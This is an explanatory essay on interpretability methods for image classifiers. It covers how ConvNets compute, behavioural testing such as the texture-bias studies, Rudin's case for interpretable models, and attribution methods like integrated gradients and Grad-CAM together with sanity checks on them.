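# Why feature visualization matters for understanding convolutional networks

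## What a convolutional network computes and what there is to explain

A convolutional network, or ConvNet, is a kind of neural network that applies the same small learned filters at every position of an image, layer after layer. It is best known for classification, in which it takes a photograph and produces a score for each possible label. Engineers set the filters by training the network on labelled photographs, adjusting millions of numbers (the weights) in small steps until the scores agree with the labels. A trained network can classify photographs accurately without anyone knowing what its internal parts detect. Feature visualization is one way to find out. Researchers generate an image that makes a chosen part respond strongly, then look at it.

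Most of this research concerns one network, InceptionV1, and one collection of photographs, ImageNet. In the 2014 ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test. Entries were ranked by top-5 error, the share of images whose true label is missing from the program's first five guesses. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presented the winner, InceptionV1, under its other name, GoogLeNet, and reported an error of 6.67%. This result averaged seven networks over 144 crops of each image; a single network on a single crop had an error of 10.07%. The contest's own paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), put a trained human annotator at 5.1% and GoogLeNet at 6.8% in the same comparison. A few months later, *Delving Deep into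 Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first published result below the human figure, so InceptionV1 has long been outdated as a classifier and is now valuable as an object of study.

### One filter on one patch

To a computer an image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel for a grey image and three (red, green, blue) for a colour one. A filter is a much smaller grid of weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products together with one more learned constant, the bias. Then it applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns any negative total into zero and leaves a positive one alone. For a filter of nine weights on a grey image:

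activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉ + b)

Take a patch with brightness running from 0 (black) to 10 (white), dark on the left and bright on the right, and a filter with a bias of −5:

```
patch          filter
1  1  9        -1  0  1
1  1  9        -1  0  1
1  1  9        -1  0  1
```

Each row contributes (−1 × 1) + (0 × 1) + (1 × 9) = 8, so the three rows sum to 24. Adding the bias gives 19, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. This number is the activation of one neuron, and people say that a neuron fires strongly when its activation is high.

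On an evenly bright patch the products cancel, so the total is −5 and the activation is 0. If the bright column is on the left, the total is −24 − 5 = −29, and the activation is again 0. So the neuron responds to a vertical edge with its bright side on the right. Because the ReLU turns both negative totals into 0, the activation doesn't distinguish an evenly bright patch from the opposite edge. A patch whose rows read 1, 9, 9 also produces an activation of 19, because the middle weights are zero, so even a positive activation doesn't identify the patch.

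The strongest possible stimulus for this neuron is a black left column and a white right column, which give 30 − 5 = 25 whatever the middle column contains. One can see this by looking at the filter, because its weights multiply pixels directly. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) observe in *Visualizing Weights* that researchers often print the first-layer weights of vision models as small pictures but seldom look at the weights of later layers, where the inputs are no longer colours.

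### From channels to layers

The network slides each filter across the whole image and computes an activation at every position. The resulting grid of activations is a channel, which some authors call a "feature map", "activation map" or "unit". Each entry in the grid is a neuron, and all neurons in a channel share the same weights.

Sharing weights greatly reduces the storage a layer needs. CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks*, the notes for a Stanford course on computer vision, gives the example of the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Its first layer has 290,400 neurons, each with 363 weights and a bias. Storing a separate set for every neuron would take about 106 million numbers, but the layer needs only 34,944 because the neurons in each channel share one set. Sharing also means that all the neurons in a channel apply the same test, each at its own place in the image, which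 is why researchers so often treat a whole channel as the thing to explain.

A layer contains many filters, and the network stacks their channels, so the layer's output is a block of numbers with three axes, two for position and one for channel. InceptionV1's first layer turns a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a block of 112 × 112 × 64. A much later layer, which Szegedy and colleagues label 4e and interpretability articles call "mixed4e", outputs a block of 14 × 14 × 832, or 163,072 activations for one photograph. The grid of positions shrinks partly because of pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

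Filters in later layers do the same arithmetic on these blocks. Each filter covers a small area but spans all the channels in the block, so a 3 × 3 filter applied to a layer of 20 channels has 180 weights. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes each neuron in InceptionV1 as a weighted combination of neurons in the previous layer, followed by a ReLU.

Adding a second layer to the worked example shows what stacking makes possible. Call the channel from that example A, and let channel B use the mirror-image filter with the same bias, so that B fires where the bright side is on the left. Now put a neuron in the next layer with a weight of 1 on A at one position, a weight of 1 on B a little to the right, and a bias of −20. A bright vertical stripe on a dark ground sets off A at its left border and B at its right border, and the new neuron's activation is 19 + 19 − 20 = 18.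 With only one of the two edges present, the total is −1 and the neuron stays at zero. The neuron therefore responds to stripes, which neither A nor B could pick out alone. Its weights, 1 and 1, can't be interpreted without knowing what A and B respond to.

Real networks repeat this many times. Each step also widens the area of the photograph that a neuron depends on. For example, if a 3 × 3 filter is applied to the outputs of another 3 × 3 filter, the resulting neuron depends on 5 × 5 pixels. The CS231n notes describe the usual progression from edges and blotches of colour in the first layer to honeycomb or wheel-like patterns in higher layers.

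### From the last layer to a label

InceptionV1's final convolutional block outputs a 7 × 7 × 1024 array. The network averages each channel over its 49 positions, which leaves 1,024 numbers, and then computes 1,000 weighted sums of them, one for each ImageNet category. These sums are the class scores, or logits. They can be positive or negative because no ReLU follows.

The last function, the softmax, converts logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. With three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 0, the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 1%. If the middle logit falls from 3 to 0, the probability of the first class rises to about 99%, even though its own logit is still 5, because each probability depends on the logits of all the classes. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article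 on generating images from a network's internal parts, treats a logit as the evidence for one class and a probability as how likely that class is given all the evidence. An explanation of why a network classified an image as a dog may be about either the logit or the probability, and the two can differ.

### Activation space

A layer's output can also be pictured as points in a space. At any one position, layer 4e has 832 activations, one per channel. If we treat these as coordinates, the network's response at that position is a single point in a space with 832 axes. The same article defines activation space as all possible combinations of neuron activations, with each neuron as one axis.

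The activations of channels A and B place each image patch at a point in a plane. An edge with its bright side on the right lands at (19, 0), the opposite edge at (0, 19), and a blank patch at (0, 0). Neuron A measures how far a point lies along the first axis. We can also measure along a slanted line, for instance by adding the two activations. The sum is 19 for both edges and 0 for the blank patch, so it detects a vertical edge whichever side is bright, which neither neuron does alone. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, like this sum. A single neuron is the simplest direction, with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on every other neuron.

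Directions matter because each filter in the next layer computes a weighted sum of activations, so information spread across several neurons is as available to later layers as information held in one. A feature is a property of the input that a neuron or a direction responds to, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Olah and colleagues make the strong claim, which they offer as a speculation to test, that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. If they are right, a complete list of features is hard to make, because a layer has a fixed number of neurons but infinitely many directions.

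### Readable numbers, unknown meanings

People often call networks like this black boxes, meaning systems studied only through their inputs and outputs, with their internal workings ignored or unknown. The difference between ignored and unknown matters for a ConvNet. A tester who feeds in photographs and counts mistakes ignores the internal workings by choice. The internal workings are also unknown, even though nothing about them is hidden. InceptionV1 has about 6.8 million weights (the sum of the layer counts that Szegedy and colleagues list), and anyone with a copy can print every weight, and every activation for any photograph.

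A printout of a network's weights doesn't show what the numbers stand for. Voss and colleagues compare the problem to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, which has all the instructions but none of the programmer's variable names. If the weight from channel 211 of one layer to channel 88 of the next is 0.4, then activity in channel 211 raises activity in channel 88, but there is little more to say until someone finds out what the two channels respond to.

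Researchers disagree about how understandable convolutional networks are. After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, Olah and colleagues reject the usual black-box picture and believe that the typical neuron, or failing that some other direction, is understandable. They also say that many researchers are deeply sceptical. The network they studied, InceptionV1, is favourable to their case. Distill, the online journal that published their work, describes it as having around 10,000 unique neurons, few enough for a group to study one by one. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) also justifies using the network on the grounds that its neurons seem unusually meaningful. A network chosen for these reasons may well make ConvNets in general look easier to understand than they are.

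### Four questions about one photograph

Suppose InceptionV1 receives a photograph of a Labrador retriever and scores that label highest. We can ask four questions about the network. The first is how often it gets such photographs right and on which ones it fails. The second is which part of this image mattered, such as the head or the lawn behind it. The third is what a particular unit responds to. Some of InceptionV1's channels, for example, appear to respond to floppy ears. The fourth is how the units produce the answer together, with a response to floppy ears combining with other responses to raise the score for Labrador.

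Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. A heatmap that highlights the dog's ear does not show whether the network detected the shape of the ear or the texture of the fur. A generated picture of floppy ears can suggest what a channel detects, but not how much that channel mattered for this photograph. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges that feature visualization helps show what the network detects but does not explain how the network combines those detections into a decision.

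Researchers disagree about which question most deserves their effort, and their answers fall into four positions:

- The behavioural position holds that what matters about a classifier is how often and where it errs, and that good tests can measure this with no account of its internal workings.
- The attribution position holds that a person who has to check a particular decision needs to know which parts of the input were responsible for it, as a saliency map (a heatmap over the pixels) tries to show.
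- The feature visualization position holds that activations and weights stay meaningless until we know what each unit responds to, and that activation maximization, which adjusts an image step by step to make a unit fire strongly, is a good way to learn it.
- The circuits position holds that an explanation has to reach the connections, by showing how features joined by weights carry out a computation that a person can follow and check.

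## The case for judging a network by its behaviour alone

Someone who uses an image classifier needs it to label photographs correctly under the conditions of use. If it does, the user has little reason to care which channel responds to floppy ears, and if it doesn't, a good account of that channel won't correct the labels. We mostly judge other people by their record too, and Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observes that humans have none of the transparency that people ask of models. He adds that if trust simply means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves it and interpretability serves no purpose. *Trust in AI* (2022) puts the view more bluntly in its full title, which says that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust and that black-box interaction is both.

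Testers can use several kinds of images. Held-out images, such as ImageNet's validation photographs, come from the same source as the training set but were not used in training. Shifted images differ from the training set in some known way, such as added blur, noise or snow. Designed stimuli are images built so that rival explanations of the network's behaviour predict different answers.

### Cats with elephant skin

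*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used designed stimuli to decide between two accounts of how ConvNets recognise objects. The shape hypothesis holds that layers combine edges into parts such as wheels, and parts into objects. The texture hypothesis holds that ConvNets rely mostly on local surface patterns such as fur. Some of the support for the shape hypothesis had come from visualizations of higher layers, which often highlighted object parts. Ordinary photographs can't distinguish the two hypotheses, because a photographed cat has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur.

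The team therefore made images that combine the outline of one object with the surface of another. They collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For objects without a distinctive surface, such as bottles, the texture picture showed many of them side by side. The team kept only pictures that all four test networks classified correctly. They then used neural style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one image with the surface statistics of another, to produce 1,280 cue-conflict images, including a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a 2015 classifier with 50 layers, labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with a probability of 71.1% and the altered one "Indian elephant" with 63.9%.

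Ten people saw each image briefly, followed by a noise pattern that limits further visual processing, and had a second and a half to click on one of the 16 categories. For the networks, the team mapped ImageNet's 1,000 labels onto the same categories. The score ignores answers that match neither cue and splits the rest into shape and texture:

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 95.9% | 4.1% |
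| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

People still substantially preferred shape when the experimenters told them to go by texture. The networks' preference for texture was weaker when the team made the images by filling silhouettes with texture instead of using style transfer, so some of the effect may depend on style transfer.

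The team then tested whether the preference came from the architecture or from the training photographs. They redrew every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting and trained a ResNet-50 on the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet. The redrawing breaks the link between surface and label but mostly preserves outlines. The network's shape share on the cue-conflict images rose from 22% to 81%. The architecture can therefore learn to use shape, but ordinary ImageNet photographs do little to encourage this. Results from BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 in which each unit covers only a small patch of the image, support this conclusion. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, a BagNet still reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet but only 10.0% on the stylized version.

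Retraining also brought practical gains. A ResNet-50 trained on both datasets and then again on ImageNet alone put the right label first for 76.72% of validation photographs, against 76.13% for a standard one. Geirhos and colleagues also credit shape preference with making networks robust, but their evidence for this is weaker. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 kinds of corruption, training on both datasets cut the average error score from 76.7 to 69.3. But a strong preference for shape wasn't enough by itself, since the network trained only on stylized images, which had the 81% shape share, scored 77.3, slightly worse than the standard network.

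The team found a preference, traced it to the training data and largely reversed it, working only from the inputs and outputs of the networks under test and without reading their activations or weights.

### How firm the texture result is

Later researchers have disputed whether "texture" is the right word. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the textures in the cue-conflict images included colour and bits of contour, and covered the background as well as the object. The buttons people clicked also showed silhouettes, which may have biased their answers towards shape. A network may also follow the more conspicuous cue when two conflict without needing that cue to classify ordinary photographs.

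Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time and recorded how much of its accuracy each network kept. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% when a filter smoothed the texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles, which disturbs the overall shape. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up local shape, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The same architecture kept 62% under a modern training recipe. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this dependence.

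The comparison isn't quite fair, though. In the team's measurements on 800 images, the texture filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that used both cues equally would therefore probably lose more accuracy from the shuffle.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that people often couldn't agree on what the cue-conflict textures were, with agreement of 0.29 on a scale where 1 is complete. They also criticise the score, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same result as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Their new benchmark presents shape and texture in separate images and scores how high the right label ranks among all the labels. The texture preference of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 falls from 0.77 on the old test to 0.49 on the new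 one, which is effectively no preference. But the new benchmark also measures something different, because a network can be equally good at recognising shapes and textures on their own and still answer with the texture when the two conflict.

The 2018 result probably holds in a narrower form. Standard ImageNet-trained ConvNets depend more on local cues than people do, but it's unclear how much of what they use should be called texture. This dispute does little to weaken the case for judging networks by behaviour, because the corrections came from further behavioural tests. But the answer "elephant" doesn't show whether the skin, the colour or a stray contour produced it, so test results need interpretation too.

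Some questions about a network can be answered from its outputs, without its weights. *UNBOX* (2026) presents a method for describing in words what a classifier associates with each class, using only its output probabilities. On a ResNet-50, the descriptions scored 0.64 for agreement with the ImageNet labels, above one method that requires the weights and competitive with another. However, the method covers only the final classes, and an outsider cannot query the channels in between.

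### Models that need no explanation

Instead of explaining a black box, people can test it or avoid using one. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people who make decisions about parole or medical treatment should use models that are interpretable by design.

Rudin's main objection is that an explanation is usually a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong somewhere. When it agrees with the original 90% of the time, the user can't tell which tenth of the explanations to distrust. Even a close imitation may use different information from the original. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict rearrest, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin answers that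 COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

Some explanations leave out too much. In Rudin's example, the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look nearly identical. Anyone who explains a black box also has two models to troubleshoot, the black box and the explanation.

Rudin offers three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences as an alternative to COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. A learning algorithm found the rules, and they predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. She suspects that simple, accurate models exist in many fields, because when a large and varied set of models fits a dataset about equally well (she calls this a Rashomon set), the set probably includes a simple one. She proposes that regulators consider barring black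 boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well.

Rudin's argument about imitation applies only in part to feature visualization. Activation maximization runs the network itself and fits no second model. But when someone looks at the resulting image and calls the unit a floppy-ear detector, that description is a small model of the unit, and it can be wrong in the way she describes.

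The standard reply to Rudin is that short rules suit tables with meaningful columns but not images, since a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels is 150,528 numbers, none of which means much alone. Rudin agrees that sparse rules over pixels make no sense and that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. Her counterexample is the prototype network of Chen, Li and colleagues, which adds a special layer to the end of an ordinary network. During training, this layer picks out parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph, the network measures how closely parts of it resemble the stored ones, and each class score is a weighted sum of those similarities, so the explanation is part of the computation. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from.

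That comparison is with the parent network, which may not be the best one available. The prototypes also still rest on ordinary convolutional layers, so a user learns that two patches match but not in what respect. Researchers continue to propose image classifiers that are interpretable by design, among them *CHiQPM* (2025) and *OPAL* (2026), which uses prototypes. But new proposals don't establish that such classifiers match the best black boxes across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, and the reply to Rudin depends on that comparison. By her own standards, the question isn't urgent for ImageNet itself, because *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, counts image classification on the internet as low stakes. It is more urgent for a classifier that reads X-rays.

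### Which aims a test can serve

Whether testing a network is enough depends on why someone wants an explanation. Lipton criticizes researchers for demanding "interpretability" without defining it, and he identifies five motives for wanting it: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. In each case, a score on held-out data does not measure something that matters when the network is used.

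Tests are a good basis for trusting a model, if trust means expecting it to perform well. They also help with a stricter kind of trust, the willingness to hand over control, which depends on which examples the model gets wrong. If it fails only where people also fail, human supervision adds nothing, and a tester can check this by comparing the model's errors with people's. A test won't give anyone the comfort of understanding the model, but Lipton notes that such understanding might serve no obvious purpose.

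It is harder to test whether a model will work under new conditions. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real because these patients received more aggressive treatment, so held-out records from the same source would have confirmed it. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, those patients would have lost the care that was protecting them. A test can reveal this problem only if it reproduces the new conditions.

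Causal insight can be about the network or about the world. To learn which property of an image produces a network's answer, an experimenter can design stimuli that vary that property and hold the others as steady as possible. Lipton has in mind causes in the world, such as whether smoking leads to lung cancer. For such causes, a model's associations provide only hypotheses, which scientists must test by experiment whether or not they look inside the model.

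Behavioural tests are least useful to someone facing a single decision. Lipton compares a bare prediction to the answer of an adviser who, when a student asks where to submit a paper, names a conference without giving a reason. Testing can show how often the adviser has been right, but not why this conference suits this paper. Likewise, comparing error rates between groups may expose discrimination, but a person who wants to contest a decision needs to know the reasons for it.

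### The inputs nobody tried

A test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to include. InceptionV1's error rate in the ImageNet contest was accurate, but counting errors on those photographs could never have revealed a preference for texture, because a cat's fur and outline appear together in them. Geirhos and colleagues found the preference because they already suspected it and built images to expose it. Their experiment, the best-known behavioural experiment on ConvNets, relied partly on work on network internals. Their suspicion came partly from earlier research showing that a simple classifier did almost as well as a whole ConvNet using only texture statistics computed from the ConvNet's activations. They made the images with style transfer, which also uses a network's internal activations to define texture.

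In medical imaging, where the stakes are higher, Zech and colleagues noticed that their network for detecting pneumonia was responding to the word "portable" on chest X-rays, which indicates the type of machine and not the state of the patient's lungs. The mistake would improve the network's score on held-out X-rays with the same markings. Rudin claims that with an interpretable model, or even an explained one, the problem would never have gone unnoticed. One example can't support so strong a claim, and studies that directly compare finding faults with and without access to a network's internals have had mixed results.

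Another gap in testing is adversarial examples, images with changes too small for people to see that make a ConvNet give the wrong label. Lipton points out that the networks they fool still do well on ordinary test data. Testers can add such images to their collections now that they are known. Supporters of the other three positions hope that studying a network's internals can suggest which inputs to try before a failure reveals them.

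## The case for attribution: which part of the image mattered

Attribution helps people who have to check a single decision, the people behavioural tests help least. Attribution methods take one input and one output, such as an X-ray and the label "pneumonia", and assign each part of the input a share of the responsibility for the output. For an image classifier, the result is usually a heatmap called a saliency map. Methods use different definitions of responsibility, so two of them can produce different maps for the same decision even when both are computed correctly.

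### Covering parts of the photograph

Occlusion is the simplest method. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. The areas where the probability dropped most were the ones that mattered. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active channel in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, so a strong activation is a poor guide to what decided the label.

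*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) groups occlusion with the methods that treat the network as a black box, so it is compatible with purely behavioural testing. Occlusion is slow because the network has to run once for every position of the square, so a 14 × 14 heatmap takes 196 runs. The covered photographs also look unlike anything in the training set. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) warn that altering pixels may lower the score merely because the network was not trained on such images.

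### The gradient and its blind spot

The gradient map replaces all those runs with one backward pass through the network. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, in which a class score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A ConvNet is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given photograph, and the weights of that function are the gradient. For each pixel, the gradient is the rate at which the score changes when the pixel changes slightly.

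To compute the map, one runs the network on the photograph and uses the chain rule to work back through the layers, finding the gradient of the chosen class's logit with respect to the pixels. Each ReLU passes the gradient back unchanged if it is on and passes back zero if it is off. Simonyan and colleagues then take the absolute value of the gradient for each colour channel and keep the largest of the three at each pixel.

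On the patch with rows 1, 1, 9, the ReLU of the edge-detecting neuron A from the first section is on, so the gradient is the filter itself, with −1 for each pixel in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. The map marks the two outer columns equally, although the left one is nearly black and the right one is bright.

These maps tend to fall on the object. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest and had a top-5 error of 46.4%. The winner's error was 29.9%, but the winner had trained on object locations, while Simonyan and colleagues' network was trained only on image labels.

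The gradient fails when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give a network with one input and one ReLU:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

In the function y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), y rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 because the ReLU is off. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would mark x as irrelevant, even though x is the only input and raised y from 0 to 1. The same thing can happen with a photograph. If the evidence for "Labrador" is already overwhelming, a small change to any one pixel may make no difference to the score.

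### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids this by measuring the gradient at many points. The user chooses a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of evidence, which for photographs is usually a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average for each pixel by the amount that pixel changed:

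IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output, i labels the pixel, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is ½, and ½ × 2 = 1, so the method attributes the whole rise in y to x.

The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Neuron A can serve as a check. Along the path from a black patch to the patch whose rows are each 1, 1, 9, the weighted total grows from −5 to 19, and the ReLU switches on after 5/24 of the path. Each bright pixel on the right gets 9 × 19/24, or about 7.1, each dark pixel on the left gets about −0.8, and the middle pixels get 0. The nine attributions sum to 19, the neuron's activation. Unlike the gradient map, they distinguish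 the bright column from the dark one.

In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, which still takes little computation. The drawback is that the result depends on the baseline. Because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a black pixel in the photograph gets exactly zero attribution with a black baseline, however much the network relies on it. In a photograph of a black Labrador, for example, any fully black pixels in the dog's coat would get no attribution.

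Sundararajan and colleagues chose integrated gradients by listing properties that any attribution should have. For example, two networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions, and two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values should get equal credit. Among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always meets the second requirement. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that other reasonable rules exist. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while a rule from the economics of cost-sharing gives each input half. They call a preference between the two somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews several later proofs that single out the straight line and concludes that none makes the method assumption-free,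 because each proof fixes the permitted class of methods and the path in advance.

### Grad-CAM

A map over individual pixels is often speckled and hard to read. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work instead with the last convolutional layer, where channels respond to larger things such as object parts but still keep a rough record of position. The method has three steps:

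1. Compute the gradient of the class logit with respect to every activation in the layer.
2. Average the gradient over all positions in each channel, which gives one weight per channel.
3. Multiply each channel by its weight, add the channels together position by position, and set negative totals to zero.

Suppose one channel has an activation of 4 at the upper left of the grid and a weight of 2 for "Labrador", and another has an activation of 3 at the lower right and a weight of −1. The heatmap shows 8 at the upper left. The total at the lower right is −3, which Grad-CAM changes to 0 because the map is meant to show only evidence in favour of the label. In InceptionV1, the logit is a weighted sum of channel averages, so Grad-CAM's weights are the network's final weights, up to a constant factor.

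The Grad-CAM map is coarse (14 × 14 for VGG-16) and takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass to compute. It also changes clearly with the class. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "tiger cat" map covers the cat and the "boxer" map covers the dog, whereas some finer methods, including guided backpropagation, give nearly the same picture for both classes. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient map but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back, which gives crisp, attractive images. Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the two maps together to get Guided Grad-CAM, and asked 43 people which of two object categories a map was showing. They answered correctly 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation.

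To check faithfulness to the network, the team compared each method's maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Although higher, 0.254 is still weak agreement between two methods that supposedly find the same thing.

### Faults that heatmaps have exposed

Attribution has a good practical record. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses with excellent accuracy on the test set. The heatmaps for one, a deep network, fell on the horse and rider. The heatmaps for the other, a Fisher vector classifier (an older design that is not a ConvNet), fell on the lower left corner of the image, where about a fifth of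 the horse photographs had a source tag, a line of text naming where the picture came from.

The team confirmed by experiment that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" response but left the deep network's almost unchanged. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the contest's organisers and participants had missed the tags for many years. Testing on held-out photographs couldn't reveal the problem because they carried the same tags.

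The deep network had a fault too. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it by grouping the heatmaps for a whole class by similarity. One group for "aeroplane" highlighted the image borders. The network took only square inputs, so the team had padded the photographs, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. People had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this, so a heatmap can contain evidence of a fault that viewers miss. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the neurons of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

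Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find a fault in an image classifier. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. It did well on held-out search results but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test set, and the heatmaps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%.

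Here an ordinary test had already shown that something was wrong, and the heatmap helped explain it. With the source tags, the heatmap came first and suggested a test that nobody had thought of. In both cases the proof came from changing the images or the training data and watching the output. At most, these cases show that heatmaps are good at suggesting experiments. The cases were also chosen because they were successes, so benchmarks with planted faults are needed to measure how often heatmaps find faults in general.

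### Randomising the network

Heatmaps are difficult to test because nobody knows what the right one looks like. If a map highlights the lawn, the method may be faulty, or the network may really be using the lawn. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) settled on a requirement that any correct method must meet, whatever the right map is. If a map explains a network, it should change when the network changes.

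"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tests heatmap methods in two ways. The first test takes an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, a later relative of InceptionV1, and replaces its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the input. At each stage, the new heatmaps are compared with the originals. The second test trains smaller networks to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, but with the labels shuffled. These networks memorised their training sets, with over 95% accuracy, but couldn't learn any real connection between images and labels.

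| Method | After randomising weights | After shuffling labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Integrated gradients | Outline of the object stays, signs are scrambled | Same |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, still looks plausible |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass, and that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the map keeps its signs. If the map ignores signs, as many displays do, the bird in their example remains visible after much of the network has been randomized, because the formula multiplies by the pixel values and the photograph shows through. If the map keeps its signs, its correlation with the original map falls to about zero almost as soon as the top layers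 are randomized.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports that an ordinary edge detector, which involves no network at all, produces pictures strikingly similar to those from guided backpropagation. Someone who expects a network to look at a bird's outline will find such a picture convincing whether or not the network uses the outline.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that the choice of images may have produced the failures. When a digit is the only thing in the picture, even an untrained network may respond mostly to the digit, in which case similar maps for the trained and untrained networks are both correct. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which they knew which part of the image mattered. In one, each image placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. After training,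 guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso, while for a random network it highlighted both halves. So guided backpropagation does depend on what the network has learned, at least on these tasks.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticise how the randomisation test is scored in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A method that outputs random noise would score extremely well, because two noise images never resemble each other. This favours gradients, which are noisy in ReLU networks. They also show that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the computation in place, since parts of the image that the lower layers ignore can't affect the output, whatever the upper layers do. When they blurred patches of photographs and measured how well each method predicted the effect, guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients,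 the reverse of the ranking in the randomisation test.

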